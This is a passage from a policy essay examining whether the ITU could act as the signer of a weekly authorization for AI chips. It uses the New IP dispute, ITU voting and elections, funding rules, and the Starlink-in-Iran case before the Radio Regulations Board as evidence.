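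Judging by the available numbers, the Doha meeting seems to have been calmer than the one in Dubai. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 (88 percent) signed the Final Acts, compared with 62 percent of the eligible delegations in Dubai. But this comparison somewhat overstates the agreement in Doha, because the Dubai text was a new set of treaty obligations, whereas a Plenipotentiary Conference mostly passes resolutions that are not legally binding.

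### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules networks use to address and forward small packets of data. It does not guarantee that a packet will arrive, or when. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told an ITU advisory group that the networks of 2030 would need something better. They called their alternative New IP.

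New IP's designers wanted networks that could deliver data within a guaranteed time, for uses such as remote surgery and holographic calls. They proposed variable-length addresses so that systems as different as small sensors and satellites could connect more easily. They also wanted to build security and identity checks into the network, though applications and separate protocols already do much of this work. The sponsors asked the ITU's study groups, the expert committees that write its standards, to develop the new architecture from the top down.

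The IETF replied in March 2020 that it had seen no evidence that the existing protocols could not meet these needs. Its engineers were already working on timed delivery. They warned that replacing the protocols wholesale would create groups of networks that could not easily exchange data with each other, and that the ITU would duplicate the work of the body that maintains IP. The RIPE NCC, which distributes Internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, raised similar objections.

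Other critics worried more about control. The *Financial Times* reported that month that the design included a "shut up command" that would let a central point in the network cut off traffic to or from a particular address. Engineers could use the command to stop a flood of hostile traffic, but it would also let a government silence a dissident. Huawei replied that it was developing the technology to meet technical needs and that scientists everywhere could take part. Britain, Sweden and the United States were among the governments that opposed the plan.

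The people who opposed New IP would probably be wary of the weekly authorization too, because it is also a central off switch. However, its signers could not use it against a single address or person.

China could not have carried the New IP proposal in the ITU's study groups with a majority alone, because the groups normally start new work only by consensus. If a draft ITU Recommendation has regulatory or policy implications, a single delegation can ordinarily stop it by opposing approval at the final meeting. New IP never came close to that stage because its sponsors failed to get consensus for the programme they wanted. The Internet kept one protocol family, and the ITU avoided another split like the one over the Dubai treaty.

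Proposals similar to New IP later appeared at the ITU under the name Future Vertical Communication Networks. In 2022 Huawei promoted "IPv6+" to developing countries at an ITU conference in Kigali, and some critics called it New IP with a new label. The criticism was only partly fair, because IPv6+ includes techniques that the IETF has standardized.

According to the DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit, supporters of the existing Internet did well in the resolutions about it at the ITU's 2024 standards assembly, after fending off a number of objectionable proposals. The Federation also said the assembly left the ITU in a good position to write standards for emerging technologies. Two years later, the Internet Society was still warning delegates about "alternative network models" that might centralize control of routing and addressing in the ITU. Sponsors can keep resubmitting a proposal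 even if a lack of consensus blocks it for years.

### State control or a voice for poorer countries

Many Western officials and engineers see these episodes as governments using the ITU to take control of the Internet, and they have some good evidence. The leaked draft in Dubai explicitly proposed government control of names and addresses, and a Chinese ministry was among the sponsors of New IP. The ITU's rules also favour governments. Companies and non-profits can attend a Plenipotentiary Conference as observers, but they can't vote, generally do not chair meetings and have few chances to speak. If authoritarian states persuade enough others to join them, they can win at the ITU on questions they would lose among engineers.

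This view overstates the danger of the Dubai treaty's text. States that censor the Internet did so before 2012 without the ITU's help, and the treaty's weak promise to reduce spam added little to what they could already do. The view also doesn't explain why Brazil, Mexico and South Korea signed.

Supporters of equal votes point out that the alternatives favour rich countries. IETF standards are free to read and use, and anyone can take part in the process. But gaining influence there takes years of expert work in English, usually on an employer's salary, and large technology companies employ many more network engineers than a small African ministry does. Voting at the ITU costs the ministry much less. In its statement to the expert group, the RCC similarly complains that wealthier states write technology treaties in regional clubs that others cannot join, then decline to negotiate at the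 ITU, where everybody has a seat.

That argument is a strong complaint about who gets to take part but a weaker defence of particular proposals, because a government's vote may not serve the people it represents. For example, some states want rules that would make the sender of Internet traffic pay the network that receives it. The Internet Society expects such rules to raise costs for small operators and harm users in developing countries. India and Kenya, which had as much reason as anyone to want a stronger voice, did not sign the treaty in Dubai.

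In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) writes that the open battles between democracies and authoritarian states over Internet governance appear to be fading, and concludes that the United States has, overall, prevailed. She was the chief career official in the US government's handover of oversight of ICANN to the Internet community. The US contract expired in 2016, which in her view undermined the charge that Washington controlled the Internet.

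Other evidence also supports her view. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed the multistakeholder model in 2025 and made the Internet Governance Forum, where all the groups meet, permanent. Gibson reports that the members reached consensus on their priorities in Doha. But Alexander published her article on 20 November, a week before the conference ended, and she had long worked for one of the sides. The states that wanted more government control were also still filing proposals that month. They may have lost the argument about the Internet for now without giving up the claim that governments should decide such things together, as equals. A power to switch off AI chips would give them a much stronger reason to press that claim.

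### The war with Iran reaches the Council

Members also bring the ITU disputes that have little to do with technical policy. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran, which retaliated against infrastructure across the Gulf, according to The New Arab's *UN to assess Iranian attacks on Middle East telecoms* (2026). Jordan and the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council took the matter to the ITU.

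The Council responded at its spring session with *Resolution 1436* (2026), in which it condemned Iran's "widespread unlawful targeting" of civilian objects in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, including telecommunication services and submarine cables. It declared these attacks contrary to the ITU's Constitution and Convention. It also told the directors of the three sectors to monitor the attacks, assess the damage and find money for the work. The Council cited the ITU's commitment to safety of life as one of its reasons. A lawyer might use the same clause to defend withholding a chip authorization.

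Iran had submitted its own draft, *Proposal for the Adoption of a New ITU Council Resolution* (2026), which asks for help rebuilding broadcasting and telecommunication networks damaged by "acts of aggression". In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali Bahreini before ITU Council*, Bahreini (2026) rejected the Gulf states' allegations and argued that political resolutions are uncommon in the ITU's history and could compromise its neutrality. He presented Iran's text as purely technical, although its title refers to aggression, and asked the Council to treat similar cases alike. The Council adopted the Gulf and Jordanian text by consensus but took no decision on Iran's because it lacked consensus, according to The Jordan Times' *UN to assess Iranian attacks on Middle East telecoms* (2026).

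The dispute continued in Doha. The Republic of Ghana's *Protection of civilian telecommunication/ICT infrastructure in situations of armed conflict* (2026) proposes a general principle, worded so that states that disagree about which targets are lawful could support it. PressTV's *Iran hails ITU resolution on wartime damage to telecommunications infrastructure* (2026) credits Iran with a resolution at the conference. PressTV is Iranian state media, and the public cannot check the resolution's wording or how far Iran succeeded because the Final Acts are restricted. The Council's resolution from the spring is public, and it shows that the ITU takes sides in a war when its members agree to.

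The condemnation may well have been deserved, but on 11 March the UN Security Council had already condemned the attacks. The members' willingness to use a telecommunications body to do the same is worrying in a signer. If the ITU's Council also voted each week on the chip authorization, it would have something far more valuable to bargain with. A group of states with enough votes could withhold the authorization until it got what it wanted on a war, a debt or a sanctions regime.

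### Votes and chips

AI computing power is far more concentrated than votes in the ITU. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, compiled data on about 500 large AI computing systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. Together, the two countries had about 90 percent of the measured computing power but 2 of the ITU's 194 votes, or 1 percent. These shares of computing power are rough, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and companies have built much more since. Taiwan, which has many chip factories, has no vote.

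These shares limit what a majority could achieve. A soft pause requires cutting compute by at least 90 percent. If only the United States kept the trusted chip out of its data centres, the signers could stop about 25 percent of the compute in the Epoch data. If only China did so, they could stop about 85 percent. If both took part and every other country refused, they could stop about 90 percent. On these figures, either the United States or China could defeat a pause alone, while the other 192 governments together could barely do so.

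The United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sign the Dubai treaty in 2012. China signed it, and so did South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI chips, so the split did not exactly follow the chip industry. Rules for the weekly authorization would not necessarily divide the members the same way, but the majority could again adopt a text without the few states it most needs.

The telecommunication regulations survived this because operators can connect calls under two versions of a treaty, or under private contracts outside both. The RCC's suggestion that willing states go ahead and leave the others on the old text makes sense for that kind of rule, but it does not work for a soft pause, because AI developers in the countries that stayed out would keep going and gain on everyone else.

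A state that disliked the rules would do best to refuse them before installing the chips, since leaving the treaty later would not restart chips that had been idled. This gives the United States and China a strong reason to settle the voting rules before they agree to anything. They would be foolish to accept a system in which a simple majority, made up of states with few chips, could idle nearly all American and Chinese chips.

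Consensus would protect them, but its effect depends on the default when members disagree. If the ITU may sign only when everyone agrees, any one government can stop the world's AI chips by objecting. A single government could instead prevent a pause if the ITU signs automatically unless everyone agrees to stop. This second arrangement is close to how New IP failed, and it would suit a country whose companies were ahead in AI. Voting would remove the single-country veto but allow a majority to overrule the minority, as in Dubai.

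States with few chips still have a fair claim to a say, because an AI disaster or a long pause would affect them too. They might even be better judges of when to stop, because they have less money invested in the hardware. But their votes can't get the trusted chip installed in American or Chinese data centres. Before asking the other 192 members to vote, anyone who wanted the ITU to sign authorizations would need the United States and China to agree on when it may refuse.

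## The 2022 and 2026 leadership elections and who pays

Even if the United States and China agreed on when the ITU may refuse to sign, ITU officials in Geneva would still have to apply the agreement every week. Governments elect the ITU's leaders and fund their offices, so they could influence whether the ITU signs without changing the rules.

### How the ITU chooses its leaders

The ITU has five elected officials: the Secretary-General, a deputy, and the directors of the three bureaux that serve the radio, standards and development sectors. Most UN agencies have only one, the head. Only governments can nominate candidates, and the deadline for the Doha conference was 12 October 2026. The ITU asks each candidate for a CV, a photograph and a vision statement (*Elections*, 2025).

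Delegations vote by secret ballot, first for the Secretary-General, then for the deputy, then for the three directors at the same time. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win. If nobody gets a majority in three ballots, the top two candidates from the third go to a fourth. The ITU's election guide normally requires at least six hours between the early ballots and twelve before the last one, which leaves delegations time to bargain. Officials can serve up to two four-year terms in a post and then run for a different one.

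The secret ballot protects a small country that wants to vote against its creditor, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether a candidate had won by promising to sign somebody's chip authorization.

Seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board are divided by region.

| Region | Council seats | Board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 9 | 2 |
| Western Europe | 8 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe and Northern Asia | 5 | 2 |
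| Africa | 13 | 3 |
| Asia and Australasia | 13 | 3 |

All members vote on every region's seats, so a candidate needs support from far beyond its own region. If a second ballot doesn't break a tie for a Council seat, the conference chair draws lots. Africa and Asia together have a majority on the Council, with 26 of the 48 seats. The Asian seats include China's, and usually those of Japan and South Korea, but most of the 26 go to countries with few advanced chips. The Netherlands, despite its importance to the chip industry, did not stand for the Council in 2022.

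### Houlin Zhao and the claims of Chinese influence

Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. He had joined the staff in 1986 and won six elections in a row, two each for director of standardization, Deputy Secretary-General and Secretary-General. In 2018 he ran unopposed and received 176 votes, according to IP-Watch's *UN International Telecommunication Union Re-elects Leadership Another Four Years* (2018).

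Zhao's critics, many of them in Washington, thought he used the office to help China. In April 2019, while the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their mobile networks, Reuters reported that he had told journalists there was no proof the company's equipment was unsafe. In 2017 the ITU had signed a letter of intent with China to cooperate on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Critics also linked his tenure to the growing number of proposals Chinese companies sent to the ITU's study groups.

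Zhao's defenders could reply that a Secretary-General does not write standards or vote on them. Chinese telecommunication companies had become some of the largest in the world and would have sent engineers to Geneva whoever was in charge. China's New IP plan failed during his second term. He also could not have won 176 votes without the support of many of the governments that later complained.

This is a good defence of what happened in the study groups, but it is less convincing about what a Secretary-General does control, such as partnerships and public statements. If the members gave his office the job of signing a weekly authorization, that job could be much closer to those activities than to writing a standard.

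### Bucharest, 2022

Zhao had served his two terms, so the post was open when the members met in Bucharest in September 2022. Russia nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy telecoms minister who had also worked for Huawei. The United States nominated Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who had worked at the ITU since the 1990s and ran its Development Bureau.

Bogdan-Martin campaigned on bringing the Internet to the 2.7 billion people without it, with help from private companies. Ismailov promised a "human-centric" Internet, according to 6GWorld's *Elections completed for ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*. His opponents focused more on a June 2021 joint statement in which Russia and China called for a larger ITU role in Internet governance and more of their own people in its governing bodies. CircleID's *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2022) accuses him of a "divisive techno-political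 agenda".

Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25, according to the ITU's *Election results* (2022). Of the 172 delegations present and voting, the other eight must have cast blank or invalid ballots. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) reports that people in the industry had expected her to win but were surprised by the margin.

In *US Defeats Russia in a Battle to Control the Future of the Global Internet* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, took the margin as a sign that few countries support the Russian and Chinese vision of the Internet. The other votes in Bucharest make this doubtful. According to the ITU's *الانتخابات* ("Elections"), China won its Council seat with 135 votes, and its candidate for the Board, Jianjun Cheng, won with 123. Cuba, which restricts the Internet heavily, received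 161 votes for the Council, two more than the United States.

Russia received 73 votes and lost its Council seat, while its ally Belarus received 44. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, and many delegations were probably voting against the invasion rather than against Russia's views on Internet governance. Even so, nearly three times as many delegations voted for Russia to sit on the Council as voted for a Russian to lead the organization.

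### Doha, 2026

Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*, and received 164 of 173 votes. Some of the other posts were much harder to win.

| Post | Bucharest, 2022 | Doha, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Bogdan-Martin (United States) 139, Ismailov (Russia) 25 | Bogdan-Martin, 164 of 173 votes |
| Deputy | Lamanauskas (Lithuania) 105, Lee (South Korea) 59, Purcell (Samoa) 12 | Darwish (Bahrain), 90 of 177 votes in the final ballot |
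| Radiocommunication | Maniewicz (Uruguay) 174, unopposed | Fournier (France) |
| Standardization | Onoe (Japan) 93, Jamoussi (Tunisia) 65, Zielke (Germany) 21 | Onoe (Japan) |
| Development | Zavazava (Zimbabwe) 101, Bereaux (Bahamas) 63, in the third ballot | Leosk (Estonia), who defeated Zavazava |

The election for deputy secretary-general went to the last possible ballot. Carlos Baigorri, the head of Brazil's telecommunications regulator, received 56 votes in each of the first two ballots, and Adel Darwish of Bahrain received 54, according to TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026). In the third, some of Baigorri's supporters moved to Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas. Baigorri fell to 51 and was eliminated, while Darwish stayed at 54. If turnout was about the same as in the final ballot, Bereaux must have led with around 72. Darwish then gained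 36 votes and won the final ballot with 90 of 177. Bereaux received at most 87, and if he received exactly that many, he would have won if two of Darwish's delegations had voted for him instead.

Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe lost the Development Bureau to Nele Leosk after one term, which Alexander calls a "stunning upset". His defeat leaves Africa, which has 13 Council seats, without any of the five top posts. Alexander also writes that democratic nations now control the ITU's leadership. Four of the five winners come from democracies, but Darwish is from Bahrain, a monarchy that has banned its main opposition parties.

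Russia lost again, winning a seat on neither the Radio Regulations Board nor the Council. Its Board candidate, Nikolay Varlamov, received 58 votes, behind Azerbaijan's with 111 and Kazakhstan's with 70, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026) reports 72 votes for Russia in the Council election. The region's Council seats went to Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania.

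The ITU's secret ballots provide little evidence for one diplomat's claim to Reuters that Russia's chances at the UN were rising. The diplomat said this was because some countries want to trade with Russia again and are reluctant to oppose it openly. Varlamov won a Board seat in 2018 with 121 votes, according to that year's ITU results, then got 57 in 2022 and 58 in 2026. Russia's Council vote fell by one between 2022 and 2026. Varlamov came closer to a seat in 2026, finishing 12 votes behind Kazakhstan compared with 19 in 2022, but mainly because Kazakhstan's vote dropped.

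China and the United States both won seats on the Council and on the Board. No American or Russian candidate had won a place on the Board in 2022. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026) that China has sat on the Council continuously since it took up its place in the ITU in 1972. Cheng won a second term on the Board and is due to chair it in 2027. Xinhua describes him as a director of China's National Data Group. Board members work part-time, so they often have employers at home, and a national data company could easily have an interest in whether AI chips keep running.

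The United States and China, which have the most AI computing power, therefore have seats on both of the organs that might hold a key, while Russia has a seat on neither. That might make the scheme more acceptable to the American and Chinese governments. It would also give Russia a reason to reject the signer, although Russia has only a small share of the world's AI chips.

### What a hostile winner could do with the key

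The damage would depend on where the ITU kept the key. If the Secretary-General's office did the signing, the winner of the election would take over the key. Bogdan-Martin's new term begins on 1 January 2027, seven weeks after the vote. With the same gap, an outgoing leader who distrusted the successor would have about seven signatures left to issue.

If a hostile leader refused to sign, the chips' owners and their governments would notice within a week. A leader who kept signing regardless of any evidence of danger would be much harder to detect, because a signature doesn't show whether the signer considered the evidence.

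Winning the deputy's post takes fewer votes than amending the ITU's Constitution. Darwish was elected deputy with 90 votes, while an amendment could have needed as many as 120. The post also matters because, under the ITU's Convention, the deputy takes over if the Secretary-General's post falls vacant.

The main legal protection is the rule that officials may not take instructions from governments, but events at other international bodies suggest that it could fail under serious pressure. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the police organization Interpol, disappeared while visiting China. Interpol received his resignation within two weeks, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for bribery. Whether or not the charges were true, a rule against taking instructions gives little protection to an official whose own government can arrest him.

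The United States has forced out an international official by other means. In 2002 it campaigned to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful a year later, after a successor had taken over.

Ambition could also weaken the oath. Zavazava's defeat shows that incumbents can lose, and a first-term Secretary-General who had paused the chips would soon have to ask 194 governments for another term. The two-term limit only partly removes this pressure, because officials can stay on by changing posts, as Zhao's long career illustrates. A single longer term, with a ban on running for any other office afterward, would be better for a keyholder.

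At the ITU itself, it is hard to find a decision that a change of leader reversed. Hamadoun Touré of Mali promised consensus in Dubai but could not prevent a vote. Houlin Zhao of China did not get New IP adopted. The reviews of the telecommunication regulations began under Zhao and continued under Bogdan-Martin, with no more agreement than before. The Council condemned Iran while an American ran the ITU and the United States was at war with Iran. This looks bad, but the complaint came from Iran's neighbours.

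One reason may be that the winners tend to come from inside the ITU. Zhao and Bogdan-Martin had spent decades on the staff, and Darwish has run the regional office for the Arab states since 2020. Another is that members made all of these decisions themselves. The record is therefore fairly reassuring if the Council or the conference decides when to sign, because the Secretary-General would only carry out the decision. It is much less informative if the Secretary-General decides, because no ITU leader has held a comparable power.

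### Contributions and arrears

At each Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's member governments choose how many contributory units to pay, from 40 down to one-sixteenth of a unit for the poorest countries. A unit has cost 318,000 Swiss francs (CHF) a year for well over a decade. The United States and Japan have long been the largest payers, with 30 units each, or CHF 9.54 million a year. China raised its contribution to about 20 units in the late 2010s, or roughly CHF 6.4 million a year.

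The United States pays only about 9 percent of what governments contribute to the ITU. It owes 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, where a formula based mainly on national income sets each country's share. A government can normally reduce its ITU units by no more than 15 percent at a time, so a member cannot lawfully cut its contribution to nothing in protest and stay.

The United States can fail to pay, though. Under No. 169, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach its dues for the previous two years, so the United States could withhold almost CHF 19 million and still vote.

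For a very poor country the limit is much lower. One-sixteenth of a unit is CHF 19,875 a year, so a state in that class loses its vote when it owes CHF 39,750. A richer government could influence an election cheaply by paying off a poor country's arrears shortly before a conference, gaining a grateful voter for about the price of one or two advanced AI chips. Doing this for ten such countries would cost under CHF 400,000, and the margin in the deputy's contest in Doha was much smaller than ten votes.

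The ITU's budget is around CHF 160 million a year, including fees from companies and charges for services. That would buy fewer than 7,000 AI GPUs at $30,000 each, and a large data centre has many times that number. The ITU's finances seem to be in decent shape. Alexander credits Bogdan-Martin with achieving a budget surplus by controlling spending more tightly and using AI for translation. The ITU says she promised at the Council's 2026 session that the leadership would keep making the organization more efficient.

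The ITU is small enough that large gifts could influence it, as could budget cuts. A chip company or a wealthy government could easily afford to give it more than its whole annual budget. The treaty bans officials from having financial interests in telecommunications businesses, but this would not prevent such a gift, because the money would go to the organization. If the ITU signed chip authorizations, it would have to refuse large gifts from anyone with a stake in them, or at least disclose the gifts.

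### The United States as a member and payer

The United States has left several international bodies since January 2025, when President Trump gave notice that it would quit the World Health Organization. That withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 the administration announced that the country would also leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. In January 2026 it ordered withdrawals from 66 more organizations and UN bodies.

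The ITU was not among them. The Associated Press reported at the time that the administration wanted more influence in UN standard-setting bodies where it competes with China, such as the ITU. The American mission in Geneva had already nominated Bogdan-Martin for a second term, and the ITU sent the nomination to its members in November 2025 in *Candidature au poste de Secrétaire général* (2025). Alexander notes that Europe and the Trump administration are cooperating in the ITU despite their strained relations elsewhere.

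It is less clear whether Washington has paid its dues in full and on time, since it has withheld money from much of the UN system during this period. Its seats on the Council and the Board do not prove that it has, and neither would a vote in Doha, because a member can be more than a year behind and still vote.

If the United States stopped paying, the ITU would lose about 6 percent of its total income. That would hurt, but it would be manageable compared with the loss at the World Health Organization, which cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth after losing its largest funder. Signing one message a week, even with a secure room, spare equipment and staff on call, would probably cost a small fraction of the ITU's budget, and members could pay for it years in advance from a separate fund.

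A country that wanted its chips to keep running would also have little reason to withhold funding, since the chips would stop if the signing office closed. The danger is greater from a state that wanted a pause, or did not mind one, and could pass off its refusal to pay as an ordinary budget dispute.

The threat to leave is more serious than the threat not to pay. Washington has shown it will carry out such threats, and the ITU would be much less useful to other countries without the country where the world's largest satellite operator is based. But American companies need the ITU's frequency system for those satellites, so leaving would hurt the United States far more than saving CHF 9.54 million would help it.

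## The order to switch off Starlink in Iran

SpaceX, an American company, is the world's largest satellite operator and runs the Internet service Starlink. Since October 2023, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board has been telling Norway and the United States to have SpaceX disable the Starlink terminals in Iran, but the terminals still work. This is about as close as the ITU has come to doing a signer's job, because the Board told powerful states to switch off equipment they preferred to leave on.

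### Why the Board thinks the service breaks the rules

A Starlink customer uses a dish, or terminal, to exchange radio signals with satellites. Because the dish transmits, the Radio Regulations treat it as a radio station. No. 18.1 forbids private persons and companies to operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government it is subject to, which for a dish in Tehran is Iran's. According to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, which collects the Board's decisions on the case, Iran has never licensed the service or received an application for a licence. Iran told the Board that people import the terminals illegally and register them at addresses abroad.

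Foreign governments come into it through Resolution 22, which binds them in three ways.

- Terminals may transmit from a country only if that country has authorized them.
- The notifying administration of the satellite system must, "to the extent practicable", limit the terminals in a country to authorized ones.
- A government that finds unauthorized terminals must do what it can to stop them, and the notifying administration must cooperate as far as possible to resolve the matter.

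SpaceX registered Starlink through Norway, so Norway is responsible for it at the ITU. The filings named the United States only as an "associated administration". By March 2026 the United States had also become a notifying administration, because it had brought into use frequencies of another satellite system that supports Starlink.

The Board also relies on Resolution 25, which deals with personal communications by satellite. Norway objected that this resolution covers only services below 3 GHz, far below the frequencies that Starlink's dishes use. The Board replied that the operative text mentions no frequencies.

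### From the complaint to the order, 2023 and 2024

In September 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody, the United States eased its sanctions on communication technology for Iranians, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he was activating Starlink in Iran. The Board considered Iran's complaint at its meeting of 20 to 24 March 2023 and asked for details. Iran then tested a terminal on its own territory and showed that the terminal could reach an Internet exchange in another country. The Radiocommunication Bureau wrote to Norway on 1 June but had received no reply when the Board met again that summer.

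In October 2023 the Board asked Norway and the United States to act immediately to disable the terminals in Iran. SpaceX's terms of service forbade customers to use a terminal where it was not authorized, but the Board held that the company was still responsible for disabling terminals that people used in such places. De Selding wrote in *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran* (2023) that the Board was "clearly unimpressed" by the two governments' answers.

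The United States replied that an operator could not practicably verify every terminal's location. By then SpaceX had disabled the terminals Iran had identified, but Iran reported that the service still worked. The Board noticed that people who connected from Iran saw a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that the network was systematically checking their location. The Board rejected the American claim in March 2024. Space Intel Report's *Radio Regulations Board RRB* reported the decision on 11 March and referred to "obviously disingenuous" comments.

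Yvon Henri, then the Board's chair, opened its meeting of 24 to 28 June 2024 by warning that two of the cases went beyond regulatory issues into governments' own policies, and that outsiders would closely scrutinize the decisions, according to the ITU's *Minutes of the 96th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2024). Starlink was evidently one of the two. The Board "strongly urged" both governments to disable the terminals as SpaceX had done in several other countries, where it had cut off service by location.

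At its last meeting of 2024, the Board clarified that once a government had reported unauthorized transmissions, the operator had to act as far as practicable, even if that government could not say where the terminals were. SpaceX did not have to track terminals licensed in other countries or remove Iran from its coverage area. The Board regretted that the two governments' replies had not focused on solutions.

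### 2025 and 2026

Norway and the United States then argued that Iran had given no evidence of unauthorized terminals. At its first meeting of 2025, the Board found that there was evidence and urged Norway to stop the transmissions, remotely if necessary. It also agreed to publicize the case on a web page, the strongest measure it had left. Iran had asked for the page before, and the Board had twice called the request premature.

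At its meeting of 14 to 18 July 2025, the Board acknowledged that Resolution 22 doesn't explicitly require an operator to locate and disable terminals remotely, but held that the duty was implied for an operator that could do so. By the meeting of 10 to 14 November, Norway had made clear that it would not enforce the Board's decisions on its operator without an explicit requirement in the rules.

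SpaceX had weakened the practical argument a few weeks earlier by announcing that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. The Board cited this as proof that the company could disable terminals. At the same meeting, it concluded that an associated administration has no obligations under the Radio Regulations, although it had spent much of 2023 and 2024 telling the United States to comply in that capacity.

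The Board next met from 23 to 27 March 2026, during the war and less than a month after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Norway did not respond. Iran asked the Board to begin suspending SpaceX's filings. The Board found Norway in breach of the rules and again urged both governments to act, but decided that it had no authority to suspend frequency assignments for this kind of violation. The ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record one member, Fianko, saying the Board had exhausted its tools and had no mandate to enforce anything. Mario Maniewicz, the Bureau's director, said it must keep urging compliance even if this sometimes seemed futile.

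Neither Norway nor the United States replied before the meeting of 29 June to 3 July 2026, and the Board repeated its decisions, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). It also cancelled the frequency assignments of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, because China had not answered the Bureau's requests for evidence that the network was still operating. The ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) records that the Board had done the same to two Mexican networks the previous November. China and Mexico therefore lost filings because they did not reply, while Norway and the United States faced no penalty for their silence. The ITU can also cancel a filing when nobody pays the fee for it, and its *Minutes of the 99th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) mention American filings in this connection. Its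 rules do not provide for cancelling a network because it is operating in defiance of the Board.

By then the Board had considered the complaint at eleven consecutive meetings. It has referred the problem to the next world radiocommunication conference, which will meet in late 2027, about four and a half years after Iran first raised it.

### What has happened in Iran

Iran has relied mainly on its police and on jamming. Vesti's *СМИ: иранские власти собираются продолжать бороться со Starlink* (2026), a Russian report based on one by Al Jazeera, says using or owning a terminal carries six months to two years in prison, and importing or deploying terminals carries up to five years. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, secretary of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace, said the country had disrupted Starlink during the unrest of January 2026, according to APA's *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate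 target* (2026). A member of the ITU's staff told the Board in March that, strictly speaking, international law does not prohibit Iran from jamming Starlink reception on its own territory.

These methods have probably restricted Starlink more than the Board has, but they have not removed it. On 4 October 2026 Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador and complained that Norway had taken no effective action. Iran said the Board's decisions obliged Norway to prevent the transmissions, according to Press TV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026). *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), an article on an Iranian opposition group's website, also reports the summons. Ten days later the authorities were promising to continue the crackdown and restrict the Internet further, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets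 Starlink as 'tool of war'* (2026).

### The American challenge to the Board's mandate

The United States now also disputes the Board's authority, in addition to what SpaceX can do. In its submission to the March 2026 meeting, it argued that the ITU Constitution limits the Board to radio frequencies and does not let it rewrite what governments agreed at their conferences. It said governments had deliberately drafted the rules on unauthorized terminals narrowly. They had also put the subject on the agenda of the 2027 conference, and the United States argued that this proved they had not yet agreed to the duties the Board was announcing.

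The Board answered that No. 96 of the Constitution requires it to consider matters that its Rules of Procedure cannot resolve. One member, Linhares de Souza Filho, did not think that urging governments to follow existing rules exceeded anyone's mandate. Another, Beaumier, said that the governments proposing amendments for 2027 wanted to spell out a duty that already existed. Cheng pointed out that the resolution behind the agenda item describes unauthorized use of such terminals as prohibited.

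The Board has a much stronger case on whether the terminals are legal. The rule about licences is old and clear, and neither Norway nor the United States seems to deny that Iran may refuse to license Starlink. A duty to disable terminals remotely is harder to establish, since the Board itself admits that the text does not state one. But the text requires cooperation to the maximum extent possible, and SpaceX has cut off terminals by location elsewhere, so it is hard to believe that it could not do the same in Iran. A government may still reasonably say that a duty this intrusive should come from a conference of states rather than from the Board's twelve part-time experts.

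The Starlink dispute concerns radio transmitters, which the ITU's treaty plainly covers, yet the United States still rejects the Board's authority over them. If the ITU refused to sign an authorization for AI chips, the United States would have a much stronger case for objecting, unless members had first amended the treaty to cover chips.

### The human rights objection

During the protests of January 2026, Iran shut down the Internet, and Starlink became one of the few ways left to send news and pictures out of the country. If Norway and the United States had obeyed the Board, they would have helped the government complete its blackout. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which Iran is a party, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A ruling that people may communicate by satellite only with their government's permission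 is hard to reconcile with that freedom when the government uses that power to silence them.

The United States described the protests and the shutdown in its March submission. The ITU's staff thought much of this information was beyond the Board's remit, and the Board did not discuss it in its decision.

The Board can reply that it applies the treaty as governments wrote it. The Constitution lets a state cut off communications, and the licensing rule makes no exception for governments that abuse their power. The rule also protects democracies. A Chinese satellite company needs American permission to serve customers in the United States, and the US government would be very unlikely to accept a decision by the Board's twelve radio experts that its reasons for refusing were inadequate. If the Board enforced the rule only for governments it approved of, it would soon lose its authority with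 the others.

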